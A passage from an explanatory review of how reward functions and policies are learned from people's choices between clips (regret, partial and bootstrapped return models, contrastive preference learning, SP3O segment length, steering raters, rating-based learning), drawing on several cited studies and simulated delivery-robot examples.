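People took into account where the segments started and ended. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, they tended to choose the segment in which the van's position had improved more (p < 0.0001). The regret model also predicted their choices better. Its average penalty, calculated in the same way as in training, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. The difference between the models is small, as the regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 0.56 and the partial return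 model about 0.54. Answers of "same" keep both penalties high, and the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the figures don't show how well either model would predict choices between ordinary pairs.

A third model did better than both, with a penalty of 0.55. It estimated separately how much weight people gave to the start value, the partial return and the end value. With the weight of the partial return set to 1, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. The regret model assumes 1 and −1 for these two weights, and the bootstrapped return model assumes 1 and 0. These people therefore gave almost full weight to where a segment ended, but corrected for where it started only about half as much as the regret model assumes. With exactly half the correction, segments C and D above would both score 1, and the model would predict an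 even split.

Knox and colleagues then used the choices to learn reward functions. This is harder under the regret model, because regret depends on optimal values, which change every time the procedure adjusts the reward. Their method starts with 70 policies that are optimal for randomly chosen rewards. For each policy and each state, it calculates in advance how many moves, coins, collisions and so on the policy would lead to. It then multiplies these counts by the current guess at the rewards to get the value of each policy, and uses the highest value in place of the optimal one. This is slower than summing rewards, and somebody has to list the features that can affect the reward.

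With about 180 choices or more, agents trained on either model's learned rewards were always close to optimal, although those from the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced a near-optimal agent more often, though the difference in scores wasn't statistically significant for the smallest sets. The researchers also tried an expected-return model, which is the bootstrapped return with the correct optimal values. It never did better than the regret model on these measures. But the researchers didn't test Marklund and Van Roy's version, which is meant for people whose estimates may be wrong.

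The partial return model did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data. On the first 1,437 choices, it produced an agent that scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. The regret model scored 0.999 on the same data. The partial return model failed because the two segments in each pair had the same number of moves, which left the zero point of the learned reward undetermined, so the model couldn't determine whether an extra move was good or bad. The second batch included pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other, and the researchers set the reward after the end of the game to 0. When they removed those pairs, the score fell back to −12.7. The partial return model's worst failure in this study is therefore weak evidence about whether people look ahead.

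The study provides good evidence that people can look ahead from the end of a short clip, but the evidence comes from one simple game. The researchers had taught participants to maximise the van's total earnings, which encourages them to think about the rest of the trip. In the 2017 experiments, researchers told raters to judge only what they saw. People might look ahead or judge only the clip, depending on their instructions, and later experiments vary the interface to test this.

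### What could a learner recover from perfect answers?

Knox and colleagues also make a theoretical argument for regret. They consider a learner with unlimited data on a person's choices between all possible pairs of segments, where the person chooses exactly as a preference model describes. They call the model *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits those choices has the same optimal policies as the person's true reward.

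The regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the segments at the top of the person's ranking contain exactly the actions that are optimal in each state. A learned reward that reproduces all her choices must produce the same ranking, so it must make the same actions optimal. This holds even if she never makes an error.

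The partial return model can fail this test. Suppose the agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the win were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action. But a person who compares partial returns without error ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third in both cases, so her comparisons can't show the agent whether to gamble, however many she makes. By contrast, the regret model predicts that she will prefer even a losing gamble to the safe action when the win is 11, and the safe action even to a winning gamble when the win is 9.

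Errors can help here, because under the Bradley–Terry formula their rate depends on the size of the gap between two segments. However, the person would mistakenly prefer the safe action to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Telling the two apart would therefore take a lot of data, and would also require people's errors to follow the formula exactly.

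Partial return has two other weaknesses, whether or not people's answers contain errors. The first is the undetermined zero point, which caused the score of −12.7. The second is that a single-step segment has the same partial return whatever the discount factor, so choices between such segments can't show how much the person cares about later rewards, even though this can determine which policy is best.

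These proofs show what answers based on regret would reveal, but not that people give such answers. The extra information has to come from the person, who must know which actions are optimal and what happens long after the clip ends. Her choices are more useful for training if she knows this, but the proofs don't apply to people who don't.

### When a learned advantage passes for a reward

If people choose by regret, most existing systems use the wrong preference model, yet many work well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If the choices express regret, the per-step numbers that best predict them are advantages, which a standard procedure treats as rewards.

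For the delivery robot, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot spends a step and needs another to get back. An agent that uses these advantages as rewards can get at most 0 in total, by always driving towards the door, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that if the highest advantage in every state is 0, using exact advantages as rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. Training can also become easier, because the agent learns immediately whether a step was good instead of having to wait for the delivery. In their simulations, agents learned faster from learned advantages than from the true reward.

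But the numbers that a procedure learns from real data aren't exact, and the zero point is again undetermined. Suppose every number comes out 1.5 too high. A step towards the door now earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so the robot gains 1 point each time it steps back and forth, and it can do this for ever without delivering the parcel. A robot that takes the action with the highest number in each state doesn't have this problem, because adding 1.5 to all the numbers doesn't change which one is highest.

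Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, and the results differed in 75. In 73 of these, they could predict which method would do better from whether the agent could gain by looping and whether the best policy ended the task. Including steps with a reward of 0 after the end of the task brought the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. So the mistake is often harmless, but it can make an agent avoid finishing a task or rush to finish it.

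Learned advantages, like learned values, depend on the layout of the building, so a system that relies on them would need new answers from people whenever the layout changes.

The paper also reinterprets how chatbots are trained. The usual method learns a score for each response and then trains the model to maximise that score one response at a time, as if the rest of the conversation didn't matter. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the later effects of the response. The computation is the same under both readings. The paper's experiments use simulated preferences on small grids, so they don't show which reading fits the people who rate chatbots.

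### Training a policy without a reward

If comparisons reveal advantages, a system may not need a reward model at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train the policy directly on people's choices. They start from a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which the optimal policy π* takes it:

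$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where α is the size of the bonus. Putting this into the regret model, and leaving out discounting, gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{B}\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{A}\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)}$$

The sums run over the steps of each segment. Suppose α is 1 and the robot's current policy takes each of the two actions in segment A with probability 0.8 and each of the two in segment B with probability 0.2. The formula predicts that the person chooses A with probability 0.94. If she chooses B, training makes the actions in B more likely and those in A less likely. The zero point is no longer a problem, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1.

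Hejna and colleagues prove that this method finds the optimal policy when given unlimited choices based on regret. They tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step segments. When each segment appeared in only one comparison and the agent had direct access to the state, the method beat the earlier ones on five of the six tasks. When the agent used camera images instead, with the same kind of comparison data, the method did about as well as one that first learns a reward, while training 1.6 times as fast and using less than a quarter as many parameters. The researchers generated all these choices from each segment's regret, as estimated by an expert agent, so the tests matched the method's assumption that choices are based on regret.

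The researchers also tested the method on real choices that another group had collected for simulated walking and hopping robots, with only 100 or 500 choices per dataset. On one hopping dataset, the method scored 109, against 89 for the version that learns a reward first, but on one walking dataset it scored 48 against 72. The researchers suggest that the walking choices may not follow the regret model, since they came from one person applying rules planned in advance. If so, how well the method works depends on how the person answered. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses the method as its starting point for learning policies that must also respect safety limits.

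### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that people know which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy object that we often want AI systems for decisions that people can't make well themselves. The person in the earlier example chose segment B because she believed in a connecting door that doesn't exist. If the learner has an accurate map of the building and is designed to assume that she does too, it has to account for why she considered taking two steps away from the goal a good decision. It would naturally infer that there is something valuable at the end of that corridor, and the robot would learn to go there.

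A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits two functions to her choices, a reward for each step and a value for each state in which a segment can end. It can attribute her mistake to the value function without changing the reward. The learner can separate the two because a state's value counts only when a segment ends there, while its reward also counts when a segment passes through. If she likes segments that end in the corridor but gives no credit for driving through it, the corridor has a high value for her but no special reward. After training, the system can discard her value estimates and work out the long-run results from the reward and its own knowledge of the building.

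Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two axioms. The first is that a reward function can express the person's preferences between entire futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she has a fixed, possibly mistaken picture of how the agent will act and how the world will respond, and that she prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it.

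Their Alignment Theorem has two parts. First, some pair of reward and value functions reproduces all of her preferences between segments through the bootstrapped return. Second, in any such pair, the reward function also expresses her preferences between entire futures. So the learner doesn't need to find out what she believes. In the proof, her beliefs enter the reward only as a constant subtracted from every step. This constant makes no difference because the theorem assumes that tasks never end. A delivery robot would therefore need a "finished" state to stay in after the delivery.

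The second axiom also limits what the person can believe. In the future she imagines, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state must not depend on where it starts. She can believe that a wrong turn delays the robot, but not that it changes the robot's situation permanently. The stairwell example breaks this condition if she thinks the robot ends up either finished or broken for ever, depending on whether it falls. The theorem then gives no guarantee, although irreversible harm is one of the results people would most want an agent to take into account.

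Marklund and Van Roy simulated two judges on a 5 by 5 grid to see whether the separation works with limited data. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One believed the walls were solid, while the other believed a robot could leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the opposite side, so she considered every corner close to the goal. Each judge compared random three-step segments and chose according to her own bootstrapped return, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner recovered the same reward function from both judges, even though they made different choices.

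Learning 25 rewards and 25 values to a typical error of 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, took about 15,000 choices. At the three to five seconds per comparison that people took in the 2017 experiments, this would be 12 to 21 hours of work. Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the judge's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8, because the choices then depended more on differences in imagined futures than on differences in reward. Pairs that end in the same state reduce this problem, since the value estimates cancel out. A practical system would share what it learns across similar states, so it might need fewer choices per state. It might also need less accuracy, because an agent can behave well with an imperfect reward.

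The simulated judges' beliefs were also more fixed than a real person's would be. The second judge repeatedly saw segments in which a robot moved into a wall and stayed where it was, but the judge kept believing that robots can pass through walls. Marklund and Van Roy mention letting beliefs change as a possible extension of the model.

They also worked out what happens when a learner assumes the wrong preference model. The table shows whether the learned reward is sure to match the judge's goals if the learner has unlimited choices to learn from. For the two regret rows, they assume the learner knows how the environment works.

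| How the judge chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner can handle a judge who uses partial return because it can set all the value estimates to 0, but the regret learner can't. Suppose a robot loses a tiny fraction of a point for each step it stays in its charging dock, nothing for the step that takes it out, and 1 point for every step outside. A judge who compares single steps by their reward will prefer the one that leaves the dock. The regret learner interprets this preference as a judgment about long-run results and sends the robot out. This is consistent with simulations by Knox and colleagues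 in 2022, in which learning with the partial return model from choices based on regret worked better than the reverse.

All three learners can go wrong when the judge chooses by regret and has mistaken beliefs. In that row, she scores each action by where she believes it leads, even if the segment shows something else. If she believes there is a connecting door where there is only a wall, she approves of a robot that drives into the wall, and all three learners learn that driving into it is good.

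Real people may not do this, since they can see that the robot hasn't moved. Suppose a person scores the segment by the states it actually shows, but misjudges what those states are worth. If she also corrects for the start state, fully or by half, the bootstrapped learner will put part of her estimates into the step rewards. But over a complete delivery, the estimates for the states in between cancel out, leaving only those for the start and the door. These are the same for every route from a given starting point, so the fastest route still has the highest total. The half correction that Knox and colleagues found would then do little harm, at least in tasks like this one, where nothing happens by chance and every run ends at the door.

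How well these guarantees hold for people is still uncertain. Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 experiments as a sign that people anticipate later rewards, because the reward functions learned in them reflected later rewards. But that result came from the artificial comparisons, so it doesn't show that people look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy's own judges were simulated and built to follow the bootstrapped model. A test with people would have to give two groups the same goal but different beliefs about the environment, and check whether the learner recovers the same reward from both.

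## How should segments be cut and the question put?

Where the clips stop, which clips are paired and what the question asks all affect how much a person's answer depends on a forecast. She has almost nothing left to predict if she watches the delivery robot all the way to the door, but nearly everything if she watches only 2 steps in the middle of a corridor. Shorter clips do provide more answers to learn from, because she can watch ten clips of 2 steps in the time she needs for one run of 20.

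### How long should a clip be?

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse this trade-off for a method that trains a policy directly on choices between segments, without a reward model. Their preference model is a form of bootstrapped return. The person adds up the rewards she sees and then adds her estimate of how the policy she is watching will carry on. She doesn't need to know the best way to act, as she would under the regret model, and she can extrapolate from the behaviour in the clip. For a segment of *L* steps with discount factor γ, the score is

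$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r_k \;+\; \gamma^{L-1}\big(Q(s_L,a_L)+\xi\big)$$

Here *Q* is the return this policy would really earn from the last step onward. The person's error ξ can be anything between −ν and ν.

Methods that learn a reward work out the long-run results by themselves, so a forecast that gets into the reward can do harm. SP3O, by contrast, relies on the person to forecast what happens after a clip, because it has neither a reward model nor a component that learns the values of states. Assmus and colleagues prove that if her forecasts are correct, a small change to the current policy that raises its average segment score also raises its full return. If she judged only what she saw, as the raters in the 2017 experiments were told to do, all clips from the middle of the corridor would score the same, and the robot would learn nothing from them about which way to go.

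The researchers also work out how large the error can be. If the person views *N* steps in total, she sees *N*/(2*L*) pairs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate of the policy's average segment score is, with probability 1 − δ, wrong by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term is the sampling error, which grows with *L* because longer clips mean fewer clips. The second is the forecast error, which shrinks with *L* because discounting reduces the weight of whatever comes after the clip. The table applies the formula to 10,000 viewed steps, a discount factor of 0.95 and a probability of 95%. The policy's value can be at most 20 here.

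| Steps per clip | Pairs | Weight of the forecast error | Sampling error | Total if ν = 1 | Total if ν = 2.5 | Total if ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 2.88 | 5.38 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.63 | 1.21 | 1.84 | 2.79 | 4.37 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.08 | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 3.12 |

Of these three lengths, single steps have the lowest bound for a person who forecasts well, and 50 steps have the lowest for a person who forecasts badly. For someone in between, 10 steps is slightly better than either. Longer clips do better when people watch more steps in total, because more viewing reduces the sampling error but not the forecast error. With 40,000 steps, the sampling errors halve, and 50 steps would be best even when ν is 2.5.

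The benefit of longer clips depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.999 instead of 0.95, the forecast error would still have a weight of 0.95 after 50 steps, so a clip would have to be many hundreds of steps long to make much difference. The bound also assumes that the learner receives each segment's score, but with real people it has to infer the scores from their choices. It also assumes that the person's error is the same at every clip length, although a longer clip shows her more of the agent's behaviour and might improve her forecast.

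### What the experiments on length tested

No people took part in the SP3O experiments. For three simulated robots (a four-legged one, a two-legged runner and a swimmer), a program computed the choices from the true reward. The researchers compared SP3O with two methods that learn from choices between complete runs, Online DPO and P3O, and showed the simulated judge the same number of steps in each case. They also included ZPG, which compares complete runs from two slightly different policies.

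SP3O held steady or improved as the tasks got longer. Online DPO improved on the four-legged robot but got worse on the other two, and P3O got worse on the swimmer. At the longest horizon, SP3O beat every other method on all three robots with at least one of its three segment lengths (5, 20 and 50 steps). A separate test on the runner varied the segment length from 5 to 40 steps and the number of steps shown from one sixteenth to twice the usual number. The best length rose with the number of steps shown, as the bound predicts.

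These results depend on a judging program that forecasts much better than a person would. Its forecast for the part after the clip was the return that the same run went on to collect. This forecast can be off because that run was lucky or unlucky, but never because of a false belief about the robot or its surroundings. The experiments therefore don't show how well SP3O would work with a person who expects a clumsy robot to drive perfectly.

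The comparison with complete runs also showed the judge the same number of steps for each method, but did not ask for the same number of answers. For a horizon of 1,000 steps, the methods that use complete runs received 45 pairs at each of 100 updates. SP3O with 20-step segments would receive 2,250 pairs per update for the same number of steps. The simulated judge answered every pair 50 times so that the learner could estimate how strongly the judge preferred one segment. In total, SP3O would need about 11 million answers, and each of the other methods 225,000. At three seconds per answer, the lower end of what people needed in the 2017 experiments, 11 million answers would take more than 9,000 hours. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only cases where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest reducing the burden with AI judges or a learned model of the judge's preferences.

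In their other experiment, they trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. SP3O compared single sentences, while the other methods compared whole continuations of a prompt, all using toxicity scores from a program. For continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. When the continuations were two or four times as long, SP3O needed fewer training steps to reduce toxicity, and the other two methods needed more. The program scored each sentence by itself, so nobody had to forecast anything. Toxicity is an easy case for short segments because an insult is visible in the sentence that contains it. It would be harder to judge a sentence that commits the writer to a bad argument three paragraphs later.

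Knox and colleagues also varied segment length in the appendix to their 2022 paper. They used 30 small grids similar to their delivery game, segments of 1 to 20 random actions, and simulated judges who chose by either partial return or regret. The learner always assumed the model that the judge used. Longer segments clearly helped when judges used partial return and made no errors. The rank correlation between segment length and how often the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour averaged 0.80. When these judges made errors, the correlation was 0.51 and the improvement was smaller. For judges who used regret, length had no significant effect without errors and a barely visible one with errors.

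This pattern makes sense if longer segments help mainly by containing more of the consequences, since a judge who uses regret counts the later ones anyway. At 20 steps, the two models performed about equally well. Knox and colleagues describe the trade-off a little differently, suspecting that longer segments make credit assignment harder but give the learner information about more combinations of events.

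The two sets of tests also held different things constant. Knox and colleagues kept the number of comparisons the same at every length, so a judge of 20-step segments saw 20 times as many steps as a judge of single steps, while Assmus and colleagues kept the number of steps the same, so longer segments meant fewer answers. Christiano and colleagues had noticed both effects in 2017, finding that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. They also found that raters needed some time just to understand what was happening in a short clip, while for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. They therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportion held, since cutting clips any shorter would have saved raters little time.

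The same considerations suggest that an agent should learn more from complete runs than from segments when answers are limited and raters judge only what they see. In SP3O, the judge knew what happened after each clip and could answer as often as needed, and both of these favour segments. Suppose instead that a team training a robot to stack boxes can collect only 300 answers, from raters who judge only what they see. Most short clips would look alike, and few would show whether the stack stayed up, while complete runs would always show it. The robot would still have to work out which movement made the stack fall, but the answers would at least depend on whether it fell. So a result in favour of segments or of complete runs is hard to apply elsewhere without knowing what the judge knew about later events and whether the researchers limited the viewing time or the number of answers.

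### Clips that end in the same state

A designer can also remove the forecast from a short clip by choosing what to pair it with. If both clips end in the same state, the person expects the same future after each of them. Her estimate of that future then cancels out of the difference in bootstrapped return:

$$\Big(\sum_{A} r_t + V(s_T)\Big) - \Big(\sum_{B} r_t + V(s_T)\Big) = \sum_{A} r_t - \sum_{B} r_t$$

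Suppose the delivery robot has to get from the post room to the lift. In clip A it takes 5 steps along the corridor, and in clip B it takes 3 steps straight through a meeting. The person may be quite wrong about what the robot will do after it leaves the lift, but her mistake applies to both clips. If she tends to prefer A, she thinks disturbing the meeting is worse than losing 2 points by taking the detour.

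These two clips also start in the same state. When nothing in them happens by chance, the start value cancels out as well, and partial return, regret and bootstrapped return all predict the same choice, so the designer doesn't need to know which of the three models describes the person. The cancellation is exact only if the future has the same weight in both scores. With discounting, a future that begins after 3 steps counts slightly more than one that begins after 5, so the clips should be equally long.

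Shared end states also make each answer more informative about the reward, which is why they helped in Marklund and Van Roy's simulations when the judge's value estimates were large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two clips have equal rewards but the person thinks one ends in a state worth 4 points more, she will choose that clip about 98% of the time, and a small change in the rewards would hardly affect this. Her choice therefore carries about a fourteenth as much information about a small difference in reward as it would if the clips shared an end state. If the end states differ by 8 points, it carries less than a seven-hundredth as much.

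Two clips that end with the robot in the same place can still end in different states. If the robot knocked over a plant on its way to the lift in only one clip, somebody may later slip on the wet soil, and the person still has to estimate how likely this is. The same applies if one route drained the battery further. A designer who matches clips only by the robot's position would leave out these later effects and wrongly believe that the forecast had cancelled out.

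Shared end states can also be hard to arrange. A simulator can easily start two clips from the same state, but their paths then have to meet again on their own. This happens often on a small grid, but a walking robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same position and speed in all its joints. Assmus and colleagues point out that even a shared start is impossible in some environments, and they designed their method to work without one. Clips that end in similar states would still help, since the person would only have to judge the difference between two similar futures.

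Some of the comparisons people most want to make can't have a shared end state. A robot that has delivered its parcel and one that lies broken at the bottom of the stairs will never be in the same state again. The designer can instead let both clips run until the task is over. If nothing can happen after either of them, both end states have a value of 0, and there is again no forecast to make. This works only if the person agrees that nothing important follows. Knox and colleagues doubt that people always see the end of a task this way, because an agent that finishes early may be free to do something else useful. A person who thinks so might prefer a quick delivery more strongly than the saved steps justify.

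### What happens when the question changes?

The length and pairing of clips limit how much there is to forecast, but they don't determine whether people forecast. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, people looked ahead from clips of only three steps. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to answer the way a given preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits people's answers.

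The three main experiments used the same delivery game. In the first, people saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it, with no instruction to use the number. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of clips. The question was also different for the trained groups, who were asked directly which path had the higher amount. In the third experiment, only the question changed. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", a second group read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

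The table shows how many choices agreed with the target model, assuming that a person who follows the model makes no errors. The training and wording experiments drew on the same 500 pairs of clips. The first experiment and the one with a second game used other pairs, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the rest.

| What the researchers changed | People (changed / control) | Target | Agreement in control group | Agreement after the change |
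|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the quantity | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to another game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then switched to another game | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
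| Changed only the question | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed only the question | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

People can therefore learn to leave the future out of their answers, and can keep doing so in a new game with different rewards. Changing the wording is much easier but has less effect. With the question about immediate outcomes, about 10 more choices in 100 matched partial return. People's choices still depended on whether the van's position had improved, so the question reduced forecasting but didn't stop it. The question about decision-making had no significant effect. In the control groups of the second and third experiments, regret already described about 70% of choices, which left less room for improvement.

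The groups in the last six rows are very small. Each person judged about 50 pairs, and the statistical tests treated every judgement as a separate observation, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results more than the tests account for. The researchers also excluded many people who didn't understand the game or preferred hitting a sheep, including 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. The first experiment has larger groups, but nobody could use its method in practice, because the designer has to know the reward already to display a clip's partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

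Training in regret didn't carry over to the second game, and the researchers think this is because learning to calculate regret and then learning another game exhausted participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained in regret rated their ability to determine the quantity at 4.6, compared with 6.0 for people trained in partial return. The regret group also reported more difficulty staying focused. The control groups had no training, yet their choices fitted regret well, so people may do better when they judge long-run results by intuition than when they try to calculate them.

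Partial return was easier to calculate than regret, but people found it less convincing. The researchers told each trained group that the path with the higher amount was always better, then asked people how often they agreed. In the first training experiment, the average answer was 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Many participants seem to have thought that a path's future prospects should count, even after learning to ignore them.

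Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned rewards from the answers. In most cases, the influenced groups' answers led to near-optimal driving more often than the control groups' did. The exception was training in partial return, which made people's answers fit the model much better but led to worse driving than the control group's answers. They attribute this to the reward's undetermined zero point, because few of the randomly chosen pairs showed one clip ending earlier than the other. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached its destination early, near-optimal driving became more common. So people who follow the assumed model closely can still train a bad agent if the designer picks the wrong pairs.

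In a last experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel, so that a good decision could have a bad outcome. They asked ten people which path reflected better decision-making, and ten others "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The second question was meant to make people judge how well the van was placed at the end, luck included. Neither question significantly increased the kind of judgement it was meant to produce. The second did make people's choices fit the regret model significantly better, which means they judged the decision more and not just its outcome. Designers can't assume that people will understand a question as intended.

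### Does this put words in people's mouths?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't try to change what people value, only how people turn their values into a choice between two clips. This is their reply to the objection that it may seem wrong to teach people what to prefer before collecting their preferences. They also consider whether the training and the displays simply helped people understand the rules of the game better. If so, one group's answers should have fitted both preference models best, but in the three main experiments each model best fitted the answers of the group that the researchers had steered towards it.

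This is good evidence that the groups answered differently, but it can't show that people's goals stayed the same, because the participants hadn't brought their own. The researchers told them what a coin, a sheep and a delivery were worth, then checked their answers against those numbers. Someone who judges a care robot or a news summary has her own view of what matters, and training in how to judge could change that view without anybody noticing. Researchers could test for this by privately giving people different goals, training them all the same way, and checking whether the learned rewards still differ as the goals do.

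How serious the objection is also depends on what the designer asks people to do. If the question covers only immediate outcomes, the person still decides how bad it is to disturb a meeting, and the algorithm works out what follows from it. Training people to calculate regret gives the designer more influence, because the "correct" answers during practice include the designer's own calculation of the future. If that calculation is wrong, people learn to repeat the mistake. Showing people the numbers makes this risk greater, since they can copy them.

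The low agreement with partial return is a problem only if somebody misreads the answers. Suppose a rater who has learned to ignore the future prefers a clip of the robot hurrying towards the stairwell to one in which it slows down. Her answer is correct as a report of what happened in the clips but dangerous as advice on how to drive, and she might say so herself. Methods such as SP3O and contrastive preference learning treat a choice as a judgement that includes the long run, so they would learn the wrong thing from her answers. A dataset should therefore record which question the raters answered and what training they had.

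A vague question such as "Which path do you prefer?" also leads people to answer from some mixture of reward and forecast, and the designer doesn't know what the mixture is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that feedback is better understood as a survey response than as a direct view of fixed preferences. They cite earlier experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system.

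They also suggest collecting two sets of answers, one for each way of judging. For the robot beside the stairwell, a question about immediate outcomes would show how much worse people think a fall is than a few extra steps. A question about decision-making would show whether they think the short route is worth the risk. If the two sets of answers are inconsistent, given how often the robot really falls, the designer has reason to suspect that people misjudge its skill.

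## Are ratings easier to give than comparisons, and do they teach as well?

A person can rate one clip at a time instead of choosing the better of two. Her rating shows how good she thinks the clip is, which a comparison doesn't. Suppose one clip shows the delivery robot driving into a wall and another shows it circling on the spot. She can rate both as "bad", but if she compares them and says they are equal, her answer doesn't show whether she is happy with both or with neither.

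A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, the same as a yes-or-no answer. A choice among five rating classes can carry up to 2.3 bits, though it carries less if most clips end up in the same class. But raters may use the classes differently. One may call a slow delivery "good" and another "ok", and a single rater's standards may change. Early in training, when the robot mostly hits walls, she may call a clip "good" because the robot gets halfway down the corridor. An hour later she may call a similar clip "bad", which gives the learner two labels for the same behaviour. Her strictness wouldn't matter if she compared the two clips directly.

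### From rating classes to rewards

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model to ratings. As in the 2017 method, the reward model adds up its predictions over each clip. The method then rescales the totals so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1, and divides this range into the rating classes so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put in it. If she called 6 of 10 clips "bad" and 4 "good", the boundary lies halfway between the sixth- and seventh-lowest totals. This adjusts for a strict or lenient rater, but not for one whose standards change while rating.

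For a clip with rescaled total *R*, the probability that the person chooses class *i*, which lies between the boundaries $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$, is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp\big(-k(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-k(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})\big)}$$

The constant *k* represents how consistently people rate. If *R* lies between the two boundaries, the product in the exponent is negative, so this class gets the highest probability. Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's actual ratings more probable.

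With only two classes and a boundary at *b*, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(k(b - R)\big)}$$

Apart from the constant *k*, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the boundary in place of the second clip. A person who calls a clip good or bad is therefore comparing it with an imagined clip that is just good enough. If *b* is 0.6 and *k* is 10, she calls a clip with a total of 0.8 "good" with probability 0.88. (Some planners ask a similar yes-or-no question about whether a reward lies above a stated bound.)

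Like comparisons, ratings don't determine the zero point of the reward, even though they seem absolute. When clips are equally long, the rescaling removes any constant added to the reward at every step.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that the formula pulls all clips in a class towards the same total, even if some are better than others. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted total and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. If the classes of three clips are 1, 2 and 0 and their predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. R4 therefore uses only the order of the ratings. If a person calls 50 clips "good" and 50 "bad", her 100 answers imply an order for 2,500 pairs, but they don't show which of two "good" clips is better.

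### Twenty people who used both formats

White and colleagues tested their method with 20 people who didn't know the tasks beforehand. Seven trained a simulated two-legged runner, seven trained a swimmer and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order, with a 10-minute break between them. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the ratings had only two classes.

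People gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. However, a comparison shows two clips, so the order reverses if we count clips instead of answers:

| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per answer | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Clips judged per minute | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Seconds per clip | 4.3 | 3.4 |

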